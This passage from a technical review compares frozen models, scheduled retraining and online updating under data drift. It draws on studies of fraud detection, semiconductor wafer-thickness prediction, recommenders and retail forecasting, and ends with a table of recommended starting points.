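| Retrained monthly from scratch on the newest three months | 18.85 | 23.41 |

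Amekoe and colleagues conclude that per-example learning isn't the better option. But the adaptive forest scored lower than even the versions of TabSRA and XGBoost that never changed after their initial training, so its disadvantage can't come only from how often it was updated. The type of model seems to matter more. Neither TabSRA nor XGBoost was updated after every label, so the study doesn't show what online updating would have done for the neural network.

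XGBoost did slightly worse when retrained on a single month than when it was not retrained. One month contains only around 540 frauds, and three months of data gave it far more to learn from. For TabSRA, continuing training from the old weights achieved most of the same benefit without storing the older months. In August, however, the frozen TabSRA beat the version that kept training, 20.94% to 19.56%, perhaps because older kinds of fraud had returned.

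On the same data, a single adaptive decision tree scored 1.95% with ADWIN, down from 8.80% without it. Amekoe and colleagues suspect that the detector reacts mainly to errors on genuine accounts and discards branches that recognise rare frauds.

They also tested artificial streams with average label delays of up to 70,000 examples. At every delay, the best batch learner usually matched or beat the best per-example one. One exception, with immediate labels, was a stream with a continuously moving linear boundary, where logistic regression updated after every example had the best score, 94.85% on a scale where guessing gives 50%. The model had exactly the right form for the task, much as in Dasari's artificial streams.

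### Predicting the thickness of a chip layer

Poray, Franczyk and Heller (2024), in *Model-Agnostic Machine Learning Model Updating*, studied a neural network at a GlobalFoundries chip factory in Dresden. The network uses a machine's readings to predict the thickness of the layer that the machine deposits on each silicon wafer. Measuring thickness directly is expensive, so new labels are scarce. Maintenance can also shift the readings suddenly.

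The network trained on 165,000 wafers and then processed 250,000 more in batches of 50. Poray and colleagues scaled the results so that 0 was the lowest and 1 the highest error that the frozen network reached at any point in the test. On average, the frozen network scored 0.72. The other results were:

| Update method | Every 200 batches | When error passed a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights, newest batch only | 0.71 | 0.72 |
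| Old weights, last 165,000 wafers | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| From scratch, last 165,000 wafers | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| MAML | 0.89 | 0.71 |

MAML is a meta-learning method that trains a network in advance to adapt from a few examples. The paper's abstract reports that it brought no real improvement, and neither did a method in which a second network learns how to change the weights. But ordinary retraining on a long window helped the network greatly, and continuing from the old weights worked much better than starting from scratch.

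The poor result for the newest batch isn't a fair test of online updating. The fixed schedule made 24 updates on 30 wafers each, so it used only 720 of the 250,000 wafers. An operator updating online would have trained on every batch as its labels came in.

On an artificial task with three sudden changes, the ranking reversed. Training on the newest batch cut the average error from 0.47 to 0.06, while the long window gave almost no improvement because most of its examples predated the changes. The best window therefore depends on the drift, and a method that works well on artificial data may fail in the factory. Poray and colleagues also tuned each method on the first 3,000 of the 5,000 test batches, so the methods might perform somewhat worse on new data.

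The fixed schedule did better than the error threshold, but it also made more updates (24 against 20). For an XGBoost model on the same task, the threshold did better, but it made about 80 updates against the schedule's 24. Because the better method updated more often in both cases, neither comparison shows whether the timing of the updates mattered.

### Recommenders that use both

Evidence from recommendation comes closest to a direct comparison on deep networks, because the less frequently updated model is still recent rather than years old. In the LiveUpdate tests by Yu and colleagues, each round began with a full update from the previous hour's data. The AUC losses of 0.19% to 2.24% reported earlier therefore came from skipping the ten-minute updates for a single hour. Yu and colleagues cite industry reports in which AUC gains of 0.03% to 0.07% raised revenue by 0.4% to 2.4%. If those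 figures carry over, even a 0.19% loss would matter to a large company.

These labels are clicks, which arrive within minutes, so the ten-minute updates can include new labels. If labels arrived a day late, both versions would learn from yesterday's behaviour, and an hour's difference would probably matter less.

*TBGRecall* (2025) describes a shopping recommender that picks 4,000 candidate products for each customer. With ordinary training and a ten-day deployment delay, the products the system should have found were among the candidates 23.76% of the time. With daily training that included the newest data, the figure was 29.76%. The ordinary set-up used 128 graphics processors and took five days to train on one day of data, while the daily one used 1,280 and finished in 16 hours. Much of the difficulty of keeping the model current was therefore getting enough processors. Daily training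 is still much less frequent than updating after each label, but the system may gain little from updating more often.

Some companies combine the two. The recommender in *Causality Enhancement for Cross-Domain Recommendation* (2025) trains the full model once a day and updates it during the day, starting from the previous day's weights. The daytime updates change only the tables that represent individual users and items. The shared layers stay frozen, so the features they compute remain stable. This division makes sense because a new video needs its own values in the tables within minutes, while general patterns of taste change more slowly.

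### Choosing between them

The missing experiment would replay one dataset, with each label arriving when it originally did, and compare four versions of the same network: frozen, retrained on a schedule, updated online, and both retrained and updated online. Retraining would start from the old weights where that works best, and each version would get its own tuning and the same total computing time. Operators can run this experiment on their own past data, as described in the section on late labels, and the result would be better evidence for their system than any of the studies above.

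More frequent retraining isn't always better, even when computing time doesn't matter. Zanotti calculated in hindsight the best retraining interval for each retail product. For point forecasts, it was typically three to four weeks on the Walmart data and eight to ten weeks on the weekly data. For forecast ranges, it was about two weeks on the Walmart data and four weeks on the weekly data.

Until an operator has run such a replay, these are reasonable starting points:

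| Conditions | Starting point | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels within minutes, interests that change within hours | Online updates between full updates | Yu and colleagues: higher AUC on three data sets | Fairly strong |
| Forecaster with a short training history | Online updating in preference to a frozen model | Zhao and Shen: lower error in 42 of 45 cases | Strong against a frozen model, none against retraining |
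| Small linear model, immediate labels, drastic drift | Online updating | Dasari: about 12 points ahead on two of three data sets | Moderate, since much of the drift was artificial |
| Rare outcomes, labels up to a month late | Monthly retraining on several months of data, or from the old weights | Amekoe and colleagues: better than a frozen network | Moderate: one bank, and no network updated online |
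| Factory process with a long labelled history | Scheduled retraining from the old weights on a long window | Poray and colleagues: relative error down from 0.72 to 0.06 | Moderate: one process |
| Model frozen between a few releases, abrupt or gradual drift | Fixed schedule in preference to an alarm | Dasari: at least 8.6 points ahead on artificial data | Moderate for linear models, weak for networks |
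| Old relations that keep returning | Retraining on an alarm | Dasari: 4.1 points ahead, not significant | Weak |
| Stable retail demand | Retraining monthly or less often | Zanotti: little accuracy lost on two data sets | Fairly strong, but without a test of online updating |
| Labels that take years | Periodic retraining | The staleness calculation for the loan bank | Weak: no direct test |
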